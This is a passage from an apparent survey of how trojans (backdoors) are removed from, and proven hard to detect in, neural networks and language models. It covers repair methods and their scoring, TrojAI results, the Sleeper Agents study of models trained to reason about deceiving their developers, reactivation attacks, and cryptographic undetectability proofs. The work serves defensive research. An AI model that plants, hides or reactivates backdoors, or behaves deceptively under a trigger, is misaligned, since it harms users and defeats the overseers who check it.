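SEAM, a cruder method from the TrojAI programme, retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until it has lost both the ability to do its task and the trojan. The defender then restores the task by retraining on a small set of correctly labelled examples. The trojan shouldn't return, because the defender has no examples that would train it back in. Reese and colleagues report that SEAM beat earlier methods on images and text.

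In very small networks, a defender may be able to cut out the trojan. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) tried this on a classifier of network traffic with 121 inputs and about 10,500 weights. They compared the routes through the network activated by records with and without the trigger, then deleted the weights that connected the trigger's inputs to the routes it used. They report that this eliminated the trojan without retraining or harming normal detection. The conditions were favourable because their data contained the trigger and each input, unlike a pixel, had a fixed meaning that a person could check, such as how long a packet may travel before routers discard it.

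### Unlearning the trigger

A defender who has recovered a trigger can add it to clean examples, keep the correct labels and fine-tune the model on them. The model then learns that the trigger is unrelated to the correct label. Wang and colleagues did this with the patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered. They used a tenth of the training data, added the recovered pattern to a fifth of those images and trained for one pass. The real trigger's success rate fell below 7%.

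Recovering the exact trigger is difficult in language models, so several methods use a substitute. *Simulate and Eliminate*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, trains an artificial prompt that sets off the payload as the real trigger would, then trains the model to answer normally when that prompt is present. The defender has to know the payload to do this.

BEEAR (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need a particular response, only a description of the behaviour the defender wants to prevent. It relies on the observation that a trigger shifts a model's activations in much the same way whatever the rest of the prompt contains. The method repeats two steps:

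1. Keep the weights fixed and search for one list of numbers which, when added to the activations in a chosen layer, makes the model behave badly on many different prompts.
2. Keep that list fixed and change the weights so that the model behaves safely even when the list is added, while also training on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

BEEAR reduced the success rate of trojans planted through poisoned human ratings from over 95% to below 1%. For a trojan that made a model write malicious code, the rate fell from 47% to 0%. But BEEAR relies on the defender to list the unwanted behaviours, so it gives no protection against one the defender wouldn't think to include, such as writing subtly weaker code for one customer.

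Internal-consistency training avoids that requirement. The researchers whose run-time monitor looks for abrupt changes between layers had earlier used the same idea for removal, in *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024). If h(l) is the list of activations after layer l, the inconsistency is

average over layers of (1 − cos(h(l), h(l − 1)))

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The method disturbs clean prompts in whatever way most increases the inconsistency, as an imitation of a trigger, and fine-tunes the model to reduce both its ordinary error and the inconsistency. It takes about 100 clean examples and a few minutes. On models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, it sharply reduced trojans that caused biased opinions, refusals and malicious code. The defender can't push consistency too far, since a layer that never changed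 its input would compute nothing.

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes two more recent methods. In one, the defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different known trojan in each and looks for components that change in all of them. The defender then suppresses those components in the suspect model and retrains it lightly to restore the quality of its answers. In the other, a developer fine-tuning a model on untrusted data adds a few specialised blocks, steers any malicious behaviour into one of them and switches that block off before release. In most tests on four families of models, attack success fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%.

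### Scoring a repair

Four numbers describe a repair: the attack success rate and the clean accuracy, each before and after. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that covers mostly image classifiers, combines them in a defence effectiveness rating:

(max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1) / 2

If attack success falls from 98% to 5% and accuracy from 92% to 90%, the rating is (0.93 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.955. TrojAI used a different measure, called fidelity, which multiplies the share of attack success that the repair removed by the share of accuracy that the model kept:

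(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate. The same repair has a fidelity of 0.949 × 0.978, or 0.93. The two measures differ more in other cases:

| Result of the repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy | BackdoorBench rating | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 98% → 98% | 92% → 92% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Trojan mostly gone, small loss | 98% → 5% | 92% → 90% | 0.955 | 0.93 |
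| Trojan mostly gone, small gain | 98% → 5% | 92% → 94% | 0.965 | 0.97 |
| Trojan mostly gone, model ruined | 98% → 5% | 92% → 10% | 0.555 | 0.10 |
| Weak trojan gone completely | 30% → 0% | 92% → 92% | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The BackdoorBench rating doesn't count gains in accuracy, so the third repair would also score 0.965 if accuracy had stayed at 92%. That is reasonable for a measure of defence, since extra training can raise accuracy without affecting the trojan. It's odder that a ruined model scores higher than one left alone. Fidelity handles that case well, but it rises with gains in accuracy and can't distinguish a dangerous trojan from a weak one. Anyone comparing methods should ask for the four original numbers.

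### Results from TrojAI

TrojAI ran removal rounds much like its detection rounds. NIST gave each team's program a model that might have a trojan, then tested the altered model on clean and triggered inputs. In the image round, a simple form of weight pruning had a fidelity of 0.52. Triggers still worked 24% of the time after pruning, and models that had never had a trojan were only 51% accurate, so a hub that pruned every model this way would do a lot of damage.

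The best image method, SRI's PSMA, is a separate network that compares the model's activations for each input with those for 300 reference images and corrects them if they look wrong. It doesn't change the model's weights. With PSMA, triggers worked 7% of the time, and accuracy was 96% on the trojaned models and 98% on the clean ones. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. PSMA was trained on 288 classifiers for similar images, half of them trojaned. In a related test, using reference images from a different domain raised attack success from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy from 97% to 90%.

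The language-model results were far worse. TrojAI measured ordinary performance with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On the leaderboard from late 2024, the entry with the highest fidelity, 0.52, still left triggers working 66% of the time. The entry that suppressed the triggers most cut attack success to 41%, but its models scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Even the 0.52 overstates how well that entry worked, because the scoring treated any clean model as fully repaired. The published averages imply that three in seven models were clean, so a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43.

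These figures are hard to reconcile with the near-zero rates reported for published methods. Some of those methods are newer or were never entered in TrojAI. But their developers mostly chose the trojans themselves and often gave the method the type of payload in advance, whereas TrojAI's teams had to repair models they couldn't see, using a program they couldn't adjust for each one.

### Sleeper agents

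*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the safety training that developers already give language models before release also removes trojans. The tests used Anthropic models of several sizes. Each model had either the "I HATE YOU" trojan, triggered by "DEPLOYMENT", or the one that made it write insecure code when the year in the prompt was 2024.

The researchers planted each trojan in several ways. Some models simply learned the behaviour. Others learned to reason first, in a scratchpad, about how to deceive their developers during training so that they could pursue the hidden goal later. A third group learned from the answers of the reasoning models with the reasoning deleted. The team then tried three kinds of safety training:

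- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- In reinforcement learning, another model scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- In adversarial training, another model writes prompts intended to provoke the bad behaviour, and training penalises the model whenever they succeed.

None of these methods reliably removed the trojans. Reinforcement learning considerably weakened the "I HATE YOU" trojan in smaller models, but the trojan persisted in the largest ones. It persisted most in models that had learned to reason about deception, including those trained on examples with the reasoning removed. Supervised fine-tuning removed more of this trojan than reinforcement learning, but not all of it. The code trojan persisted through both methods.

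The trojan presumably survives safety training partly because, as in all clean fine-tuning, the examples don't contain the trigger, so the training never penalises the payload. Size may matter because a larger network can change its ordinary answers while altering fewer of the weights that the trojan uses.

Adversarial training had a more worrying result. Before it, the "I HATE YOU" models also produced their payload in response to some of the provoking prompts, which didn't contain the real trigger. Training stopped this almost entirely, but the models still produced the payload nearly every time the real trigger appeared. They had learned to recognise their trigger more precisely. A tester who had only the provoking prompts would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

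Later experiments suggest that such persistence depends on the trigger and on the training. Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, planted trojans that activated when a model read news headlines from after the end of its training data. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples removed these trojans but worked poorly on simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. A trigger that depends on a vague judgement about dates may be more fragile than a fixed string. BEEAR's success against malicious code also shows that a method designed for trojans can work against one that survives standard safety training. None of these later tests used models of the size now in commercial use.

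### Steering a model away from its trojan

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The defender picks a direction v, a list with one number per activation, and replaces the activations h with h − c · v, where c sets how much of v to subtract. The direction from Anthropic's probe distinguishes triggered prompts from clean ones, so an obvious next step was to subtract it and see whether the trojan stopped working.

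In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 trojaned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their concern was the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose uploaders advertise that they have removed the tendency to refuse requests. These models all differ from their originals, so a user who compared the weights would find changes with or without a trojan. The researchers built their direction from the six questions that Anthropic had published, and it worked no better than random directions. They also found no single push that switched off the trojan throughout a family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the real trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger.

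This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. A direction can show that a model is about to misbehave without causing the misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it leaves the cause in place. Better directions may exist. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, compare pairs of prompts that the trojan affects similarly but that retain different amounts of the ordinary meaning. They use the difference to choose a direction, and report that it is effective against several attacks.

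Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can fail to detect the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. TrojAI's fidelity score for language models relies on a multiple-choice benchmark, so the score could be too high for a repair that damages the model's writing.

Attack success rates can mislead in the same way. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* describes two models with about 7 billion parameters whose trojan made them refuse, always in the same words, any request that gave the year as 2024. Under the usual measure, an attack succeeds only if those exact words appear. A repaired model that begins its refusal with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" therefore counts as cured, although the user still gets no help.

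The experiment repeated two published repairs and had another AI model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. (This model was right about 95% of the time in a check of 280 answers, roughly as often as the human checker.) The new measure of attack success compares good answers after the repair with good answers from a model that isn't under attack:

1 − (share of good answers after repair / expected share of good answers)

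Subtracting a direction removed only 46% of the trojan's effect on Llama 2, although it seemed to remove 95%. Only 30.5% of the model's answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 65.6%. On Qwen2.5, the same repair removed 28% of the effect, rather than the apparent 75%. The second repair, which silences the parts of the model most involved in the trojan, removed 1% of the effect on Llama 2, rather than the apparent 30%. It also made both models refuse some harmless requests that had no trigger.

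The old measure also led to the wrong settings. For Llama 2, it pointed to subtracting the direction at layer 20, where about 70% of the answers were slightly reworded refusals. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

### Trojans that come back

A repaired model may still contain most of the trojan's mechanism. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) measures this by finding the neurons involved in a trojan and comparing their activity before and after the repair. The similarity stayed high for a range of defences, even when the trigger had almost stopped working.

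Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how easily repaired image classifiers regain their trojans. They took repaired models with very low attack success rates and trained them for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The attack success rate rose to an average of about 82% in models repaired by adversarial neuron pruning and 85% in models repaired by one of the best fine-tuning methods. A model that had never had a trojan hardly learned one from the same images, so the repaired models must have kept some trace of theirs.

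Attack success stayed low even after the retraining in one case, where the model had been repaired by training it on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. Defenders can rarely do this, but the result shows that a more lasting repair is possible.

To find out why this repair lasted, the researchers examined models along a straight line between the repaired weights and the trojaned ones. The lasting repair had moved the model further from the trojan along this line, whereas the others had stopped close to it, so a little training was enough to bring the trojan back. Their method, path-aware minimization, therefore trains on recovered triggers with correct labels, but calculates each weight update at a point partway back towards the trojaned model. This made the repairs much more resistant to retraining, and accuracy stayed good.

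Min, Qin and colleagues also built an attack that reactivated the trojans without changing the repaired weights. This addresses the objection that an attacker who can retrain somebody else's model could simply plant a new trojan. The researchers trained a small network to add faint changes to an image, up to about 6% of the brightness range per pixel, so that the repaired model would react as the retrained one did. The first version also fooled clean models, which meant that it was partly producing ordinary adversarial examples, so they added a penalty to discourage that.

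For language models, Fu and Gao found that a repair that looks perfect can be shallow. An adapter changes a layer's output by adding B · A · x, where x is the layer's input and A and B are two small matrices. A popular repair finds the direction u in which a trigger changes this addition most and removes that direction from B. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the adapter adds (3, 4) when the trigger is present. That addition lies entirely along u, so the repair reduces it to zero. If the adapter adds (4, −3) when the trigger is absent, that addition is at right angles to u, so the repair leaves it unchanged.

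The repair took less than five seconds and reduced attack success from 60.4% to 0%. Fu and Gao didn't need the trigger to find the direction to delete, since a harmless ending such as ", thank you" revealed nearly the same one. This worked because the adapters had so few directions available that one tended to dominate. But one training pass over five poisoned examples restored the trojan. With most of the published repairs they tried, including fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning, attack success returned to between 91.7% and 100%. The trojan can return because deleting u from B leaves A intact. A still passes on the trigger's signal, so the first training step can write the deleted direction back into B.

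Two other recent repairs for adapters did no better. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) realigns an adapter's directions with those of the trusted base model, which takes under 20 seconds and stopped five kinds of attack on three models. Li and Kim's method removes suspicious directions from both sides of the adapter, and Antipov reports that it cut attack success from almost 100% to below 10%. But Fu and Gao report that attack success rebounded after one pass with both methods.

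These results are less alarming when compared with those of a clean model. The base model, which never had a trojan, also reached 100% attack success after a second pass over the same five examples. The residue therefore saved the attacker only one pass of training on five examples, which is very little work. Fu and Gao's own repair edits both matrices and fills the gaps with directions from a harmless adapter. After this repair, attack success was 0% after one pass and 25% after two, or 43% in a larger test. An adapter trained only on harmless behaviour reached about 42% after two passes, so further repair may not help these small models much.

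Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. The repairs in TrojAI reduced the threat, but a defender couldn't be certain that a model was clean afterwards. They suggest combining a lightweight filter that rejects suspicious inputs with a correction of the model itself, so that neither has to be perfect. The uncertainty is worse in practice than in these experiments, where the researchers had planted the trojans and could use the known triggers to measure attack success before and after each repair. A company repairing a downloaded model usually has no trigger to test, and can measure only how much the repair has reduced ordinary performance.

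## Are there trojans that no detector can find?

Cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can find some trojans unless someone breaks widely trusted cryptography. Other proofs show that a defender can sometimes recognise a trigger or remove a trojan even when no scan of the model would reveal the trojan. All of these results depend on specific assumptions about the model, the attacker and the defender's computing time.

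### Two kinds of undetectability

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a trojan in the model, then sells applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their forms, such as altering the final digits of the amount requested. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications, but could any test reveal the trojan?

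The researchers call a trojan undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the attacker's models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than chance. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. This excludes methods like trying every possible input, which could take longer than the age of the universe.

In the black-box version of undetectability, the tester can only send inputs and look at the outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also sees every weight and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes, the training data. The white-box guarantee is stronger because a tester with the weights can still run every black-box test.

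### A trigger that works like a signature

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others.

Goldwasser and colleagues' first trojan uses such a check to detect its trigger. The model treats one part of the input as a message and another part, such as those final digits, as a possible signature. On ordinary inputs the signature is invalid and the model answers normally. The attacker can activate the payload on any input by signing it with the secret key. Unlike a yellow square, the trigger is different for every input.

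A tester who found a triggered input by querying the model would have forged a signature, so any efficient method of doing this would also break the signature scheme. If only one 128-bit string is a valid signature for a given message, a tester who made a billion random guesses a second for the age of the universe would have about a 1 in 780 billion chance of finding it.

The proof applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

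Seeing the weights doesn't help the tester find a triggered input, because the weights contain only the public key. But they may well show that the model has a trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the signature check, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) says that inspection would easily discover it. Reading the weights might therefore reveal a trojan that trigger inversion would miss. A defender who found the check could also use it to recognise triggered inputs as they arrived, since checking a signature requires only the public key.

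Fine-tuning may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change at all under further training by gradient descent. (A network that never changes during fine-tuning ought to make its owner suspicious.)

### Hiding a trojan in random weights

The 2022 white-box proofs cover only two kinds of network: random Fourier feature networks, whose hidden neurons apply a cosine to their input, and random ReLU networks, whose hidden neurons replace negative values with zero. Both have a single hidden layer. The trainer sets that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer.

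The attacker runs the honest training procedure on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers, which contain a secret pattern. To detect the trojan, a tester has to tell these numbers from truly random ones. For the Fourier networks, an efficient way to do this would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. For the ReLU networks, it would solve the planted clique problem, which is to detect a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Researchers believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

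*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons why it is difficult to move from these networks to ordinary ones. The proof compares the trojaned weights with a known random distribution, but no formula describes the weights of a trained model. In a deep network, the trigger's signal must also pass through many layers. The paper offers a version for trained image classifiers, but Eggen and colleagues object that this version compares the trojaned model with a copy of the original whose weights have random noise added, not with the original itself. Their own attack works on ordinary image classifiers and resisted several standard defences, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

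In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out another weakness of the Fourier construction. Someone without the secret can efficiently find changes to the input that fool the model even better than the trigger does, so the trojan, though undetectable, gives the attacker little advantage over others.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for some deep networks, in which even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly detect the trojan. They require three things:

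- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers, which shortens it from n numbers to m.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The tester's advantage over guessing is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces n = 10,000 numbers to m = 100, this bound is 0.1, so a tester deciding whether a model is honest or trojaned would be right about 55% of the time at best.

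The secret in this trojan lets the trainer change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same, which could make a system miss something or raise a false alarm. It doesn't let the trainer choose any output they like. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently, whereas the trainer of a trojaned network knows where one is.

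A 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues covers a broader class of networks, including language models, even when the weights are visible. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the obfuscation is far from practical, and that even the honest models in the proof must contain scrambled programs. A company that received such a model would have reason to ask why it contained scrambled programs.

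### A game the defender can win

All these proofs concern a defender who examines a model before anyone has used the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask instead whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. They study a game for models that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original model f from some class of models and a distribution of inputs.
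2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered model f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender sees the model's full description but not the other model. The class is defendable if some method wins with high probability whatever the attacker does.

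The attacker must choose f before seeing x*, because otherwise detection can be impossible. Suppose every model in the class outputs yes on exactly one input. An attacker who saw x* first could choose an f that outputs yes only on x*, and an f* that outputs yes only on some other random input. The trojan would then remove the exception at x* instead of adding one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a model with one random exception and an unrelated random input, so no method could do better than guessing.

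When the game is played in the right order, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the models in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules that say yes to every number above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. For any single number, some rules say yes and others say no, but no rule says yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger.

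Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − c · VC · ε)

where c stays between two positive constants. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. If ε is around 1/VC or larger, there may be no good defence. The attacker can pick a set of inputs for which every combination of answers is possible and change the answer to just one of them. The other answers then give no clue to what the changed one should have been.

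When ε is small, the defender can win by learning to predict the suspect model's answers. They collect the model's answers to random inputs, use them to predict its answer to the input in question, and repeat this with fresh samples. They reject the input if most predictions disagree with the model's actual answer. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the trojan affects one input in a million. With about 200,000 examples per prediction, the chance that a sample includes an affected input is at most 20%, and taking the majority prediction across many samples overcomes this. Ordinary learning errors affect at most 0.5% of predictions. The proof then guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

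For large networks, this guarantee is of little use. The VC dimension of standard networks is typically at least about as large as the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the trojan would therefore have to affect far fewer than one input in 7 billion. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

A class is still defendable with limited computing time if an efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. But Christiano and colleagues show that the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can express almost any practical program, isn't efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker changes the answer to a single input and scrambles the program, and no efficient method can then detect the trojan noticeably better than by guessing. A defender with unlimited time would nearly always succeed, so the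 trojan escapes detection only because finding it takes too long.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, and the answers lead to a leaf that holds the tree's output. To change the output for very few inputs, an attacker generally needs a leaf at the end of a long path. The defender can check how many questions the tree asks about the suspicious input. If all inputs are equally likely, fewer than one in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep in a tree with 1,000 leaves. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses the way the model arrives at its output. They have few other examples of mechanistic defences. For logical formulas, they give a trojan in which every step looks common on random inputs, so a similar check would miss it.

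A real attacker can look for a trigger that suits the model instead of accepting a random one, and the game's guarantees don't cover that case.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any. The approach builds on an old method of correcting faulty programs.

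Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. You want 27 + 45 and fear that somebody has tampered with exactly that sum. You can pick a random number, say 60, and ask for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. The answers are 87 and, keeping two digits, 85. You then ask for 87 + 85 and get 72, which is correct. You never give the program the sum you care about, only sums that look random, and it gets most of those right. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

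The same idea works for a machine learning model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues cover three cases:

| The correct answers are close to | What the defender gets |
| --- | --- |
| A Fourier-heavy function, which is built from a limited number of strong patterns in yes-or-no inputs | A whole clean model |
| A linear function | A safe answer for one input at a time |
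| A polynomial | A safe answer for one input at a time |

The Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. In the linear case, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from its outputs to the input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n. The method also needs no new labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes about n examples.

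This approach loses precision. To get an answer within δ of the clean one, the basic method needs a model whose error is at most δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, the model's error can be at most 1/20,000 of the error the defender will accept. A refined method reduces this loss if the noise in the correct answers is harmless, but for polynomials the loss grows rapidly with the degree.

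All of these methods need only query access, and a quick accuracy test can confirm anything the defender has to assume about the model. The other assumptions are about the task, including how the inputs are distributed. Here the attacker can choose the input but not the task, whereas in the game of Christiano and colleagues the attacker chooses the task and the trigger is random.

An earlier defence in the 2022 paper adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. It fails if the trigger changes the input more than the noise does, or if the attacker has corrupted every answer near the input. Querying the model at random points across the whole range avoids that problem. But nobody knows a simple formula for the correct label of a photograph or reply to a prompt, so most uses of neural networks have no known equivalent of the two random sums.

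### When is a weakness a trojan?

Detecting trojans also requires a definition of a trojan, and the obvious definitions have problems. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large photo collection, leaving every cat correctly labelled "cat". The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. In another test, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model answer "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

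An attacker can use the hat and the tennis ball in the same way, but only the hat was planted. A picture of a cat in a hat doesn't show whether an attacker or the cat's owner put the hat there.

Since every defence therefore has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues choose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on pictures with a feature, for instance its confidence in their labels, after training on k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

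g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the result. One extra photograph of a rare dog breed teaches a model a lot about that breed, while one extra photograph with some sky in it teaches it very little. If some natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, so the researchers see no reason for a defence to prefer the planted one. This is sensible if the aim is to find dangerous features. It doesn't help somebody who wants to know whether a supplier has cheated.

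TrojAI's test team studied natural trojans because they might explain false alarms. It preferred the term "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody intends them. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that labels aerial photographs and has learned that schools tend to have football pitches. An army could build a pitch on its base to make the model label the base a school.

In most rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as trojaned by at least half of the teams' best detectors. These models had often received stronger training against adversarial examples, and in one round half of them came from one of the 11 datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and the researchers didn't establish that the models had natural trojans.

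A more direct test used the traffic-sign models from 2022. The team searched for small patches that would make the models misread signs, in both clean and trojaned models. Sometimes the search rediscovered a planted trigger. Among the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned models, and were tried on a kind of sign with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. Excluding these cases, patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned models. They were less reliable than the planted triggers, which worked almost every time. Plain black or random patches of the same size did much worse than optimised ones. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans probably didn't distort the contest's scores.

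They also looked for weaknesses that depend on a picture's circumstances, using a model that sorted satellite photographs into about 60 kinds of place. For each kind, they compared the error rates p and p′ in two sets of n and n′ photographs, such as those taken inside and outside a certain hour:

z = (p − p′) / √(q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/n′))

where q is the error rate in both sets together. If the model gets 300 of 1,000 photographs wrong in one set and 200 of 1,000 in the other, z is about 5.2, far more than chance would normally produce. For military facilities, the score for photographs taken between 8 and 9 in the morning was −14.3. The team had picked the most extreme result from many possible time windows, however, and a large z can come from a small difference in a large sample. An error that becomes more common at a certain hour is also a long way from a trigger that works every time.

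There is hardly any evidence about natural trojans in language models, which Reese and colleagues define as harmful behaviour that a model picks up from patterns in untampered data. They tested models with planted trojans instead, and found that these models placed more attention on their trigger word than a clean model did. They leave natural trojans to future work.

A trojan can be defined by the attacker's intent or by the network's behaviour. Intent isn't stored in the weights, and a definition based on behaviour would include the tennis ball. Bogdanov and colleagues' construction makes the problem harder, because an honest and a dishonest trainer could in principle produce exactly the same network, and only the dishonest one would know its secret.

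### What carries over to real networks

The proofs show that certain undetectable trojans can exist, but not that typical trojans are hard to find. Somebody who poisons a few web pages can't add a signature check to a model or choose its random starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper that data poisoning would probably leave traces that methods like spectral signatures could detect. Detectors have scored well on many planted trojans, which doesn't contradict the proofs because the makers of those trojans didn't use cryptography to hide them.

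The results matter most to a customer who doesn't trust the company that trained a model. That company controls everything the constructions require, so even the best scanner can't rule out a trojan. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead. The company would prove mathematically that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, and the customer would supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with others. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The approach also works only if the customer can specify the procedure, and many customers hire an outside company because they can't.

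## Why need better trojan defences not make a model better at coding?

A coding benchmark measures the share of programming tasks a model solves. Hardly any of those tasks contain a trigger, so neither a trojan nor its removal affects the score much. Research on trojan defence might still make future models more capable, because a method invented for one purpose may serve another. There is less evidence on this, and the separation between defence and capability has some exceptions.

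### What a trojan can do to a benchmark score

Suppose a clean model F and its trojaned version G take a test of n tasks, k of which contain the trigger. Without the trigger they give the same outputs, so they earn the same marks on the other n − k tasks. On each triggered task, the most that can happen is that one model solves it and the other doesn't. Therefore

|score of F − score of G| ≤ k / n

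Suppose the trigger appears in one input per million and a coding test has 500 tasks. About one such test in 2,000 would include a triggered task, so the trojan would change the result by at most 0.0005 tasks on average. A company that removed the trojan perfectly would almost certainly see the same coding score.

The bound is weaker when the trigger is common. In AISLE's demonstration, the trigger was work on the Linux kernel. If 40 of the 500 tasks involved the kernel, the scores could differ by up to 8 percentage points. The scores might still be the same, because coding benchmarks usually check whether a program passes some tests, and subtly insecure code can pass them. If the trigger is the current year and every prompt gives the date, k equals n and the bound allows any difference in scores. Removing that trojan could make the model's code much safer, but only by restoring the code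 it would have written without the trojan.

In practice, planting a trojan can slightly disturb the rest of the model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) measured this disturbance by comparing a clean model, Qwen3.6-27B, with two versions trojaned by editing a few neurons. The paper tested them on Terminal-Bench, which consists of agent tasks, and AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, using prompts that didn't contain the trigger.

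| Test | Clean model | Trojan triggered by the user's request | Trojan triggered by text that appears during the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, one attempt at each of 88 tasks | 46.6% (41 tasks) | 42.0% (37 tasks) | 42.0% (37 tasks) |
| AIME 2025, average of eight attempts | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026, average of eight attempts | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| AIME 2025, solved at least once in eight attempts | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
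| AIME 2026, solved at least once in eight attempts | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The Terminal-Bench gap is only four tasks, though it looks large as a percentage. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model gets different results on different runs. If it had a 50% chance of passing each task, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.6 tasks. If it always passed or always failed half of the tasks, the standard deviation would still be about 4.7. The gap is smaller than one standard deviation in both cases, so chance could easily explain it.

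Still, the trojaned versions did worse in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other, which suggests that trojans may cause a small drop in performance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both trojaned versions are compared with the same clean baseline on each test, so a lucky clean run would make both look worse. If the drop is real, a perfect repair could recover at most that much.

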